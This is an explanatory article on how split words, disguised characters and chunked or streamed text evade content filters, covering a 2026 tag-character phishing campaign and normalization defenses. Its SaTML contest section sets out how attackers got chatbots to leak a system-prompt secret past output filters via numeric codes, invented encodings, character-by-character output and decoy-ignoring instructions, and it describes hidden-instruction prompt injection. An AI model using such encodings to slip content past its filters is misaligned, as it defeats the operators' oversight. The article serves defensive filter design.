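# How Split Words, Disguised Characters and Tokenization Get Text Past Content Filters, and Which Defenses Hold

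## How a filter that matches patterns reads text

A content filter is a program that checks whether a piece of text may pass. Mail servers run one before they deliver a message, game companies run one on every line of chat, and chatbot companies often screen both the user's request and the model's answer. The oldest kind, still in wide use, is the pattern filter, which blocks any text that contains a listed string or matches a regular expression. People can try to get past it by rewriting a message so that it no longer matches, for example by replacing a letter with a digit or using another alphabet or language. Services have responded with programs that clean up the text before the check, and with trained models that classify text by its meaning. An operator needs to know which of these defenses still work against people who disguise their text, how much computing time they take, and how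 many false alarms they raise.

### Lists and regular expressions

The simplest pattern filter uses a substring list. For each entry, such as "banana", it checks only whether those six characters appear anywhere in the incoming text, in that order and with nothing between them.

A regular expression, or regex, describes a set of strings with a single pattern. The expression `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour", because the question mark makes the letter before it optional, and `[bc]at` matches "bat" and "cat". An expression can also require specific text before or after the match. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, tested tools that remove personal details from résumés before a language model receives them. One of their expressions removes a US postal code only if a two-letter state code comes before it, so it removes the digits from "TN 38103" but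 leaves "TN".

Filters like these remain in use because they are fast and cost very little to run. In that test, the regex tool took a median of 0.20 milliseconds per résumé, while three designs that added a model trained to find names took between 13 and 38 milliseconds. The regex tool caught 800 of the 900 personal details but missed all 100 referees' names, because an unlisted name has no fixed format for a pattern to match. The slower designs caught all 900, though the résumés were synthetic and nothing in them was deliberately disguised. Models that reason before they answer are slower still. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a median of about 10 seconds per verdict for a safety model that writes out its reasoning, against 68 milliseconds for one that returns only a label.

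Even AI companies use regex where they could use a model. Code that Anthropic accidentally leaked on March 31, 2026 contained a regex that detected swearing and phrases such as "this sucks" in users' messages to Claude Code, its programming assistant. The developer Alex Kim, interviewed for Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, called regex "computationally free" and said that a language model would be costly at that scale. The detector appears to log frustration without blocking anything.

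A list also works well as a first pass over a very large amount of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million training documents to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. Their list held 6,178 terms, and a document had to contain at least two to be flagged. These simple string lookups cleared about 92 percent of the documents and left the rest for a trained classifier. Running both stages over all the data would have added less than 1 percent to the computation of the training run. On a labeled test set, the list alone caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 percent of what it flagged belonged in that group. That is tolerable when a classifier checks the flagged documents, but poor for a filter that blocks people's messages outright. These results also come from documents whose writers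 had no reason to dodge the list.

A filter that matches patterns is also predictable. An operator can point to the entry that blocked a message, and users can work out what the filter will do. People interviewed for *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) found it easy to picture how word filters work, but they also found the filters rigid, because a keyword triggers them no matter who uses it or why.

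### False alarms

In April 1996, the internet provider AOL's profanity filter prevented residents of Scunthorpe, a town in England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains a vulgar word. Engineers have called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem ever since. In October 2026, the game publisher Chaosium renamed a character in its board game *Call of Cthulhu: Old Ones Origins*, partly because the old name sometimes set off automatic filters for a slur and partly because players were uncomfortable with the name. Girdwood (2026) reports in *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins* that scholars agree the name does not derive from the slur.

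A filter that blocks "banana" would also wrongly block the names of the pop group Bananarama and the bananaquit, a small tropical bird. The usual fix is to require a word boundary, such as a space or a punctuation mark, on both sides of the match. This prevents those false matches but also lets "bananas" through, so somebody has to add the plural, and then the compounds. Some operators instead keep a second list of exempt words and add an entry after each complaint.

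A filter that checks for word boundaries still blocks a listed word when it is used innocently. In February 2018, Google hastily patched its shopping search after it had displayed weapons, and the patch blocked searches for Burgundy wine and glue guns. A word boundary check would have allowed "Burgundy", which contains "gun" only as part of a longer word. It would not have helped with "glue gun", where "gun" is a separate word, because only a reader who knows what a glue gun is can tell it from a weapon.

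Adding machine learning does not automatically fix this. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's moderation tool, which uses machine learning and sits behind a blocklist. They took 20 sensitive phrases, had a language model write educational or supportive sentences around them, and sent the results to private test channels. AutoMod flagged 89.5 percent of these harmless sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow such uses.

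### Five levels of reading

A program or a person can read a text at five levels, and a reader at one level may find a word that a reader at another level does not.

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Unicode, the international character standard, assigns each character a number called a code point, such as 98 for "b", 97 for "a" and 110 for "n". A decoding rule turns the bytes into code points, and a font turns the code points into shapes on the screen. For a language model or a trained classifier, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person or model that understands the text arrives at a meaning.

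Pattern filters normally compare code points, so a filter for "banana" matches only the sequence 98, 97, 110, 97, 110, 97. The same code points can be stored as different bytes. The word "banana" takes six bytes in the common UTF-8 format and twelve in UTF-16, so a program that searches raw bytes for one form will miss the other.

| Version | As written | Levels at which it differs from the plain word | What a reader still has |
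|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | banana | none | everything |
| Leetspeak | b4n4n4 | bytes, code points, tokens, and the shapes a little | the meaning, for anyone used to the spelling |
| Homoglyph | bаnana | bytes, code points, tokens | the shape and the meaning |
| Spaced | b a n a n a | bytes, code points, tokens, and the width on the screen | the letters in order, and the meaning |
| Encoded | YmFuYW5h | bytes, code points, shapes, tokens | the meaning, after decoding |
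| Translated | ndizi | bytes, code points, shapes, tokens | the meaning, for a reader of Swahili |

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code point. In the table's homoglyph version, the first "a" is a Cyrillic letter with code point 1072, while the Latin "a" is 97. The encoded version uses Base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 ordinary characters, which is also used for email attachments.

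A substring filter that lists "banana" catches only the top row. But a person can read most of the other rows immediately, and a capable language model can often read all of them.

Software engineers met this problem long before chatbots existed. *Interpretation Conflict*, an entry in the public catalog of software weaknesses maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, covers any case where "Product A handles inputs or steps differently than Product B" and A goes wrong because of what it assumes about B. In the longer text of the entry, which appears in the University of Bamberg's *CWE-436*, the typical culprits are firewalls, anti-virus programs and other intermediaries that inspect traffic on its way to somebody else, which is also what a content filter does.

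Disguising text works only if the filter no longer finds the pattern and the final reader can still understand the message. A word scrambled until nobody can recognize it gets past the filter but doesn't convey the message. How far text can be disguised depends on the reader. Few people can decode Base64 in their heads, so it was of little use for insulting a stranger in a chat room, but a language model may decode it without help.

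### Why listing the variants fails

Listing every disguised spelling of even a short word can take thousands of entries. Suppose each letter of "banana" can appear as the plain letter, one look-alike digit or symbol, or one homoglyph. Six letters with three options each make 3⁶ = 729 spellings. An invisible character, a code point that is present in the text but draws nothing on the screen, can also go in any of the five gaps between letters. Each gap either holds one or does not, which multiplies the total by 2⁵ = 32 and brings it to 23,328.

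These assumptions are modest. If each gap could also hold an ordinary space, the total would rise to 177,147. Under the original rules, a twelve-letter word has more than a billion forms. A real list contains hundreds or thousands of words.

A woman interviewed for *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of how disabled people deal with online abuse, said she was "constantly updating" her word filters with new variations of one ableist phrase. Other participants saw their filters hide harmless comments and let hateful ones through.

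Mapping the variants back to one form takes only one rule per disguise, even though each extra letter in a word multiplies the number of variants. "Banana" has three distinct letters with two disguises each, so six substitution rules and one rule that deletes the invisible character turn all 23,328 versions into the plain word. A list with the single entry "banana" then catches every one. For the whole English alphabet, the same scheme takes 2 × 26 + 1 = 53 rules, which work for every word on the list, including any added later.

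A regex can also catch some respellings. The expression `b[a4]n[a4]n[a4]` matches eight spellings of "banana". *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) describes a tool that takes a phrase from the user and generates an expression that also matches common respellings. Its designers built it because earlier research had found that users struggle to foresee the variants.

Mapping undoes only the disguises somebody has listed, so a look-alike missing from the table gets through. Each added rule can also make the filter flag innocent text, because it erases distinctions that such text depends on. A digit 1 may stand for "l" or "i", or it may be a one. Deleting every space catches "b a n a n a" but also finds "banana" in "urban anagram". In 2008 the free wireless service of Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's own name because its filter compared words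 by sound and the first syllable sounded like an obscenity.

### Three defenses

Normalization converts text to a standard Unicode form and removes invisible characters before the filter checks it. It takes little compute and does little harm to ordinary writing, but it leaves "b4n4n4" unchanged.

Canonicalization is the wider step of converting all known disguises of a text, including leetspeak, spacing and encodings, to one form. The 53 rules above are a small example, and a fuller system would also have to recognize and decode Base64. Spelling rules can't turn "ndizi" into "banana", because the two words share only their meaning.

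A semantic classifier is a trained model that judges text by its meaning rather than by matching listed strings, so it may catch translations and rewordings. A classifier that screens requests to a chatbot or the chatbot's answers is called a guardrail model, and a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether a text is allowed is called an LLM judge. All of these classifiers still read text as tokens, so a disguise that breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces can make them misjudge the text too.

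The two cleaning steps help only if they happen before the filter checks the text. MITRE's catalog entry *Incorrect Behavior Order* describes the error of validating input first and canonicalizing it afterwards. A filter that searches "YmFuYW5h" for "banana" finds nothing, but if the next program decodes the string, the word reappears after the check. MITRE's advice, which GCVE's *CWE-180* reproduces, is to decode and canonicalize input into the form the application itself uses before validating it, and never to decode the same input twice. The rule against decoding twice matters because text can be encoded twice. A filter that removes one layer and checks the result will approve text that a later program can decode again.

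### Measuring the errors

A filter's false negative rate is the share of forbidden texts that it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero.

In the main part of the Twitch audit, Shukla and colleagues ran comments from four research datasets through AutoMod with its hate-speech filters at their strictest. AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the harmless ones.

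Even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more innocent messages than forbidden ones, because most messages are innocent. Suppose a service handles a million messages, of which a thousand are forbidden, and its filter catches all thousand but has a false positive rate of 1 percent. It will also block nearly ten thousand messages that broke no rule.

A third measure, used for disguised text, is the attack success rate, which is the share of texts blocked in plain form that pass once they are altered. It excludes texts the filter would have missed anyway. Most of the comments AutoMod missed in the main test needed no disguise, since about 90 percent of them contained no swear words. To test disguises, the auditors picked 50 sensitive phrases that AutoMod always blocked in plain form and had a language model alter each in six ways, such as adding spaces or changing the spelling.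 Some of these alterations reduced the share of phrases caught from 100 percent to 4 percent, an attack success rate of 96 percent. AutoMod still recognized a few very common slurs in every version except the one spelled backwards.

Real senders are not limited to six alterations chosen in advance for a test. An adaptive attacker knows the defense or can test against it, and changes method accordingly. This takes no special skill. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, a 2025 survey, lists deliberate misspelling among the standard problems of moderation and spam filtering. The game platform Roblox replaces forbidden words in its chat with hash signs, so players see at once that a word has been blocked. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) documents players in live chat resending masked words with letters added or dropped, phonetic spellings or changed spacing.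 Some altered the word again from one turn to the next.

A fixed test therefore gives only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve. If a filter stops 96 percent of the disguised messages in such a test, and each attempt has an independent 4 percent chance of getting through, a sender who makes fifty attempts has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and that mostly helps the sender, who can drop what failed and build on what worked. A developer who has tuned the filter on the test's disguises may report an attack success rate near zero, but that figure will hold only until somebody tries a disguise that was not in the test.

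## A 2026 phishing campaign that split words with invisible characters

In early 2026, somebody sent millions of emails a day offering business loans and lines of credit, with an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw a normal word, but a pattern filter searching for "funding" would have missed it because the invisible character split the word. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes the campaign using data from Defender for Office 365, Microsoft's email security service. It classes the emails as phishing, which is mail that poses as legitimate to get money or passwords from the recipient.

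### Tag characters

The invisible character was one of Unicode's tag characters, which most fonts don't display. Most tag characters are copies of ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks, and each copy's code point is the original's plus 917,504. The code point of "b" is 98, so its tag version is 917,602.

Engineers designed the tags in the late 1990s so that programs could invisibly mark the language of a passage. Web pages and mail headers soon had better ways to do this. In *Deprecating Unicode Language Tag Characters*, Whistler, Adams and colleagues (2010) called the scheme "an idea whose time never quite came" and retired it.

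Unicode later used the characters for flag emoji. National flag emoji rely on an international list of country codes. That list treats the United Kingdom as a single entity, so England, Scotland and Wales had no flag emoji of their own, as Emojipedia's *Emoji Flags Approved For England, Scotland, Wales* explains. In 2015, the Unicode Consortium's *Representing Additional Types of Flags* proposed placing a region's code, written in tag characters, after a plain flag emoji. Unicode approved the three British flags on that principle in 2017. The Welsh flag consists of a black flag emoji, invisible tags that spell "gbwls", and a closing tag. The Unicode Consortium's *Language Tagging and Tag Characters* mentions no current use of tag characters other than emoji sequences like this.

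By 2025, tag characters had also become well known among AI security researchers. A language model receives these characters even when a screen doesn't show them, so an attacker can use them to write hidden instructions in an email or web page. A person sees nothing unusual, but an AI assistant that reads the text may decode the instructions and follow them. Researchers call this ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the tags copy. It is a form of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads.

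### How Microsoft found the campaign

Microsoft's researchers found the loan emails while looking for prompt injection. They had written a hunting signature, a rule that picks out messages for analysts to study, and its first version matched any email with a tag character in it. It kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. As with Google's block on "glue gun", the rule correctly detected a listed item that was being used innocently. But each flag's tags always come in a fixed sequence, so a program can recognize the flag without understanding the message, and the researchers excluded all three.

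Most of the remaining matches came from email security products, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. This gave the team a fairly low baseline, so a large campaign would stand out.

The signature matched roughly 21,000 messages on Sunday, February 8, and more than 1.3 million on Monday. When the researchers opened a sample, they found single tag characters inside financial words, but no hidden instructions. The senders used the tag to split the words, much as earlier spammers had used other invisible characters.

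In its first phase, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none at weekends, which is typical of scheduled bulk mailing. Volume peaked on February 26. TNW's news report *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* notes that a chart caption in Microsoft's account puts the peak on February 11, but that chart ends about a week after the campaign began, so February 11 may only be the highest day it covers. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80 percent by late March. It dropped sharply after May 15, and small amounts continued into mid-June.

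Hundreds of throwaway domains sent about 96 percent of the messages the signature matched. On February 9 alone the senders used 148 of them. Even the busiest sent only 30,442 messages that day, a little over 2 percent of the total, so blocking domains one at a time would have achieved little. But the domain names followed a pattern. They were strings of words from loan advertising, the same words the senders had disguised in the messages, and the 20 busiest domains used only 28 different words between them. Microsoft published a search query for its customers that uses a regular expression to find three or more such words in a row in the sender's domain.

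Nearly all of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service. In two weeks that Microsoft measured, about 92 percent came from a single block of network addresses that also carries ordinary newsletters. A mail provider can't block those addresses without blocking the newsletters too, and the service's good record makes the loan mail look more trustworthy.

ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the technique on its own moderation systems and that messages with invisible characters "receive the same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents". It also said that it treats heavy use of these characters as suspicious. If this was already true in February, the disguise gave the senders no advantage at ActiveCampaign, which would presumably have sent the same mail in plain spelling. The statement does not explain how so much of the phishing mail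 got out.

### What stopped the mail

Over 99 percent of the messages triggered layers of Defender that did not depend on catching the tag characters. Several of these layers check the sender rather than the words, so splitting "funding" does not affect them. Reputation systems use the past behavior of a sending domain, network address or linked site, and authentication checks test whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Other layers look for imitations of known brands or classify the message with machine learning. An invisible character can mislead a machine-learning classifier, but the classifier can still use the rest of the message.

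TNW concluded that the evasion failed. That seems mostly right for Microsoft's customers, though the figures are Microsoft's own and cover only mail with tag characters that reached its service. Microsoft did not publish how many messages reached an inbox. If 1 percent of the peak day's mail did, that would be 23,700 messages. Microsoft also did not compare the disguised mail with the same mail in plain spelling. Without this information, nobody can calculate an attack success rate or tell whether the tag characters helped the senders. Other mail providers with different filters may have done worse.

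The senders used tag characters at high volume for about three months. The characters may have helped the mail get past some filters, or the senders may never have checked whether they did. The wider campaign began before the tag characters appeared and continued after they were gone. The security company Fortra described it in September 2025, when it targeted people applying for loans from the US Small Business Administration. A filter that looked only for tag characters would have missed the earlier and later mail.

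Many of the layers that worked here also depend on information that other filters lack. A mail service can compare a message with millions of others and check the sender's record. A guardrail model often receives only the text of a conversation, so it has little else to use if it can't recognize disguised words.

### A rare character as evidence

The tag character also made the emails easier to identify as phishing. Many legitimate lenders write "funding" in their emails, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to put an invisible tag character in the middle of the word. Microsoft therefore recommends treating tag characters outside flag emoji as a strong anomaly signal.

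Such a signal is more reliable when more attackers are using the character. If all 21,000 matches on February 8 were legitimate messages, and as many legitimate messages matched on February 9, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the second day's matches. Blocking every match would have been wrong every time on February 8 but right more than 98 percent of the time on February 9. For a high-precision rule, Microsoft combines the tag character with the finance-themed sender names, which messages from the security products and researchers in the baseline would not have.

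The signal is also easy to avoid. Once senders learn that defenders look for it, they can switch to another character or stop using invisible characters altogether.

### Removing the character before the check

Microsoft's main advice to other defenders is to "normalize before you match", and MITRE recommends the same order. For email, that means normalizing the subject and body before applying any keyword list or regular expression. For example, inserting a tag space after the third letter of "banana" produces the code points 98, 97, 110, 917536, 97, 110, 97, and deleting 917536 restores the word.

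The deletion has to include tags. Spammers have used them less often than other invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, so a cleaning program written for the older characters may miss tags. Microsoft advises defenders to test how their systems handle them. Deleting tags also protects an AI assistant that reads the mailbox from any instructions written in them.

Cleaning a copy of the message is safer than cleaning the original, because deleting every tag character from the delivered email would turn a Welsh flag emoji into a plain black flag. The program should also record that it found tag characters before it deletes them, so that later layers can still treat their presence as an anomaly.

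### Disguised spam words since 2005

Deleting invisible characters does nothing about visible disguises, which spammers used long before this campaign. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) lists spellings from real spam such as "m0rt gage" and "r-efin-ance". Some filters already used regular expressions to catch these spellings, but the expressions took a lot of work to maintain, and those from one automatic generator missed six of the paper's twelve examples. *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering* (Sharma and Lewis) describes the same problem in filters that learn from examples, which need an update for each new spelling and so are always somewhat behind the spammers.

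Lee and Ng tried to recover the original words. Their program models the writer as typing a dictionary word one letter at a time. At each step the writer may type the right letter, substitute something that resembles it, add a junk character, or leave the letter out. The program gives each possibility a probability and searches for the words most likely to have produced the text. It estimates the probabilities partly from how similar two characters look and whether they sound alike, so it can recognize substitutes that nobody has listed, which a fixed table can't do.

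Lee and Ng trained the program on 160 lines of spam that they had corrected by hand, and gave it a dictionary of 45,475 words. On 606 new lines containing 849 disguised words, it recovered 796 of them, or 94 percent. Its mistakes included turning a disguised "we can guarantee" into "the cuban guarantee" and the undisguised brand name Panasonic, which was not in the dictionary, into "pan sonic". Lee and Ng thought such mistakes would do little harm to a spam filter, because in their tests the program never turned a non-spam word into a spam word.

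Speed was a bigger obstacle. Their faster version processed 240 characters a second, so an email of 2,400 characters would have taken ten seconds. Lee, Jeong and Choi later simplified the model in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* because its size made it impractical.

Disguised spelling is itself a sign of spam, so Lee and Ng also tested whether a filter could detect the disguise without working out what the text says. A simple classifier that counted features such as unknown words and symbols inside words labeled only 70 percent of lines correctly. Half of the test lines were disguised, and it missed about 44 percent of those. A second method, which compared how well disguised and undisguised versions of their model fit each text, reached 84 percent. Ordinary email is full of typing errors, web addresses and emoticons, so strange spelling is much weaker evidence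 than a tag character.

Another drawback of visible disguises for the sender is that the recipient can see them. In 2021 Microsoft reported a steady rise in emails that used two invisible characters, the soft hyphen and the word joiner, both of which control where a line may break. One email had soft hyphens between all the letters of a heading, which a reader would have noticed only by narrowing the window until the heading broke across lines. In October 2025 SANS, a security training organization, described a phishing email with soft hyphens in its subject line, where they are much less common than in the body.

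Defenders can handle these invisible characters more easily than the spellings of 2005, because a single deletion rule restores the word exactly, without a dictionary or guesswork. But soft hyphens have ordinary uses in typesetting, so they are weaker evidence of abuse than tags.

### Reading the rendered message

Senders can also hide ordinary letters, which a program can't safely delete by code point. The same 2021 report describes emails with extra letters set in a font size of zero. If a sender hides an "x" this way in the middle of "banana", the underlying text reads "banxana". A rule that removes invisible characters leaves the "x" in place because it is a normal letter, hidden only by its formatting.

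Some senders hide whole passages this way. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that posed as offers of gift cards and rewards and contained large amounts of harmless text the recipient could not see. Senders add this text to dilute the suspicious words, because many filters score a message by how common such words are in it. Hidden text can also mislead language models. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* gives an example in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled the sentiment of a phishing email as a request for action, but labeled it as scheduling a meeting after a small amount of hidden text was added.

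One defense is for the filter to use an email's formatting instructions to find hidden passages and remove them. Cisco Talos recommends doing this before any other check, though there are many ways to hide text and a filter has to recognize all of them. Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail, but its presence alone is not enough reason to block a message, because marketing emails also use it for tracking images and for layouts that adapt to screen size.

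Optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from images, lets a filter read disguised text without a list of the hiding methods. Defender can render an email as an image of what the recipient would see, extract the words with OCR and run its checks on the result. Tag characters, soft hyphens and zero-size letters don't show in the image, so "funding" comes out whole. OCR can also turn many homoglyphs back into the letters they imitate. Rendering each message and running a recognition model on the image takes much more computing than deleting a few code points.

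OCR can also misread text that people read easily. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) altered comments in ways that people could still understand, and the accuracy of a toxicity classifier that received its text through OCR fell from 88 to 32 percent. Defender analyzes the underlying text as well as the OCR text, so an email that the OCR misreads still has to pass the other checks.

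## Words split across pieces: a 2024 filter contest and streamed chatbot output

The senders of the loan emails split a word by putting a character inside it. A word can also escape a pattern filter when the text reaches the filter in chunks, pieces that a program sends or checks separately. If one chunk ends in "ba" and the next begins with "nana", a filter that checks each chunk on its own finds "banana" in neither. This happens constantly with chatbots, because most display an answer while the model is still writing it. Network engineers dealt with the same problem in the 1990s.

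### Reassembling packets

Computers send data over the internet in packets. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and email, numbers the data so that the receiving machine can put it back in order, which is called reassembly. A network intrusion detection system copies packets as they pass and searches them for strings found in known attacks. It has to reassemble the packets into the same text that the receiver gets.

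Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular systems with a request that exploited a flawed web script called "phf". All four detected the request when it arrived in one piece and when it arrived one character at a time in numbered TCP packets. IP, the layer below TCP, can also split a packet into fragments when a link on the route can't carry it whole. None of the four detected the request when it arrived in 8-byte fragments, although the receiving machine reassembled it correctly. One had code for reassembling fragments, but its pattern matching failed on TCP data that had arrived that way.

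Reassembly can also have more than one result. If two fragments overlap and contain different data, the receiver has to choose between them. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the data that came first, while Linux in some cases kept the newer data. A detector without information about which system it was protecting could reconstruct a different text from the one the receiver got. MITRE's catalog describes this kind of interpretation conflict.

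Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed solving this with a traffic normalizer, which all packets must pass through before they reach the detector or the receiver. It removes the ambiguities and sends on a single version. For example, if a later packet contradicts an earlier one, the normalizer can replace the later data with the original. The paper identifies more than 70 such corrections, along with one ambiguity that normalization cannot remove. The prototype handled 100,000 packets a second, which suggested that an ordinary PC could keep up with a fast network link of the time.

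The normalizer changes the traffic itself. If a mail filter cleans only a copy, the recipient's program still gets the original and may interpret it differently from the filter. A normalizer avoids that risk, but it alters what people send.

Reassembly also takes memory, because the detector has to store fragments until the rest arrive, and an attacker can send large numbers of fragments without ever sending the rest. Ptacek and Newsham also pointed out that a detector that only watches copies of the traffic is "fail-open", meaning that if the detector crashes, the traffic continues without it.

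### The SaTML contest

A chatbot's filter faces a difficulty that a network detector does not, because the chatbot can follow instructions about how to write its text. A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, tested what filters can do about this. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams tried to protect a secret string of six random letters and digits in a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Other teams tried to make the chatbot reveal the string. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2.

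A defense could have three parts, each at most 512 characters long. The first was extra instructions in the system prompt, such as telling the model to keep the secret. The second was a Python filter, a program that could alter or replace the model's answer. The third was an LLM filter, in which a language model edited the answer or refused to pass it on.

These conditions were unusually good for a pattern filter. It had only one string to block, it had the exact text of that string, and a random string hardly ever appears in an innocent answer.

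The organizers tested each defended chatbot on ordinary questions, since a chatbot that refuses everything would never leak a secret. They received 72 defenses from 39 teams and accepted 44. Attackers could first experiment freely against copies of each defense with random secrets. In the scored round, the secret was fixed, teams lost points for every new chat, and each team had ten guesses per defense. These rules encouraged attackers to adapt to each defense.

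Attackers broke all 44 defenses at least once. Of the 65 teams that attacked, 35 extracted at least one secret. About 4 percent of the chats succeeded (5,461 of 137,063), but each defense faced more than 3,000 chats on average.

Most of the filters searched for the secret and some of its likely variants, such as different capitalization or letters spaced apart. One winning team's filter also covered Base64 and two similar encodings. Attackers got past such filters by having the model present the characters separately, as numbers, or in an encoding they had invented during the conversation. For example, "banana" written in Unicode numbers is 98, 97, 110, 97, 110, 97, which contains no letters but can be converted back with a Unicode table. Some attackers asked for only one or two characters at a time, so no single answer contained the whole secret.

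The team whose filter covered Base64 suggested that future filters look for the secret's characters across separate pieces of output, within one answer or over several. This is reassembly again, but the pieces carry no numbers to show which belong together. A filter that allowed any gap between the letters would find "banana" in "bring a pen and an apple", and it would find more such false matches as the conversation grew longer.

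All three winning defenses also put decoy secrets in the system prompt. Attackers who received a decoy often noticed that the same string kept coming back, and told the model to ignore it. Two of the winners used the Python filter to change the capitalization of every answer, because the secret was case-sensitive. A six-letter secret has 2⁶ = 64 possible capitalizations, too many to try in ten guesses. Attackers responded by having the model describe each character's capitalization in words, which were still readable after the filter changed their case.

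Six of the seven best defenses used Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was more capable and better at following the instructions to keep the secret. One winning team's explanation was that Llama-2 revealed the secret more easily but changed it only slightly, so a filter could still recognize it. Once attackers got GPT-3.5 to reveal the secret, it could follow complicated instructions for encoding it. Current models can follow far more complicated instructions than GPT-3.5 could, so their output should be harder to filter once an attacker gets them to reveal a secret, though getting them to do so may also be harder.

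Some filters even helped the attackers, because they changed the chatbot's behavior only when an answer contained the true secret, so an attacker could confirm a guess without using up one of the ten guesses allowed. Roblox's hash signs give players similar feedback.

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that filters are likely to fail because "the attacker can just try until the filter is bypassed", while nobody can update the filter constantly. They expected filtering to be even harder when the forbidden content is a topic, such as misinformation, rather than a known string. The contest supports their conclusion well, since the defenders had the easier task of protecting a known string. However, 512 characters is very little room for a filter, and a real service can suspend an account after the first hundred suspicious attempts.

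The organizers also warned against testing with single messages. About 15 percent of successful chats contained four or more attacker messages, compared with 6 percent of unsuccessful ones.

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations*, Maloyan (2026) sorts the successful bypasses into four classes: splitting words, writing characters as numeric codes, framing the request as a programming task, and misdirecting the model through the context of the conversation. Maloyan names two countermeasures: normalizing the input and isolating the system instructions from the rest of the context.

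Normalization in the narrow sense would stop few of these. Canonicalization can rejoin split words and turn standard numeric codes back into letters, so it stops the first two classes as long as somebody has listed the splitting method or code. It has to run on the model's answers as well as the user's requests, because the disguised secret is in the answer. It can't undo an encoding that two parties have just invented, and it helps against a programming task only if the output is in a form the filter can recognize. Misdirection makes the model more likely to answer, and changing the spelling doesn't prevent that, but isolating the instructions might help.

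### Finding a word in a stream

A language model writes one token at a time. A service could check the whole answer before sending it, but a long answer would leave the user looking at an empty screen. Most chatbots therefore stream the answer, sending the text while the model is still producing it. The filter then has to work on chunks, which can end anywhere, even in the middle of a word.

*StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a reference page from Amazon Web Services, shows a chatbot's greeting split into chunks of at least three characters, starting with "Hel" and "lo, ". A pattern filter that checked these chunks separately would miss "Hello". The default interval is 50 characters, which makes such splits rarer but does not prevent them.

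Filters usually solve this by carrying over some text from one chunk to the next. If the longest entry on the filter's list has m characters, the filter has received at most m − 1 characters of any entry that is unfinished when a chunk ends. It therefore has to keep the last m − 1 characters and put them in front of the next chunk before it searches.

The word "banana" has six characters, so the filter keeps the last five characters it has seen. If the first chunk is "I ate a ba", it keeps " a ba", counting the spaces. When the next chunk, "nana today", arrives, the filter searches " a banana today" and finds the word. Keeping four characters would have been enough here, but the filter would have missed the word if the cut had come after "banan".

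If every chunk is a single letter, the five characters carried over must come from the text so far, not only from the latest chunk. The filter must also clean the text before it carries characters over. In "b a n a n a", any five characters include at most three letters, so a filter that keeps five characters of uncleaned text can miss the word even if it deletes the spaces afterwards.

Cuts between chunks can also cause false alarms. A filter that matches only whole words may treat the end of a chunk as the end of a word. If the filter bans "banana", and one chunk ends with "Banana" and the next begins with "rama", it blocks the name of the pop group Bananarama. To avoid this, it has to wait for at least one more character before it decides.

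A matcher doesn't need to carry over text if it stores its state. For "banana", the state is how many of the word's first letters the text so far ends with. After "I ate a ba", the state is 2. If "nana" comes next, the state rises to 6, which is a match, but a "t" would return it to 0. In 1975, Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a method that does this for a whole list of words while reading each character of the text only once.

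### Text that is already on the screen

By the time a filter matches "banana" in streamed output, the service may already have displayed "ba", or most of a longer forbidden passage. The application can delete text from the screen, and several Chinese chatbots do withdraw answers halfway through. But the user may already have read the text or taken a screenshot, and a program receiving the stream may have saved it or acted on it.

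To prevent this, the service has to hold text back until it is safe to release. For a list of fixed words, it never needs to hold more than m − 1 characters, and the matcher's state shows which ones. After "I ate a ba", the service can release "I ate a " and hold only "ba". If the next letter is a "t", it releases "bat" immediately, so the user will hardly notice the delay.

Regular expressions can make the delay unlimited. In the expression `banana.*split`, `.*` stands for any number of characters, so "banana" can be on the first page of an answer and "split" on the last. No fixed number of carried-over characters is enough to catch every match. A matcher that keeps its state can still detect the pattern, because it only has to record that "banana" has occurred. But to avoid displaying any of the matching text, the service has to hold back everything from "banana" until "split" appears or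 the answer ends.

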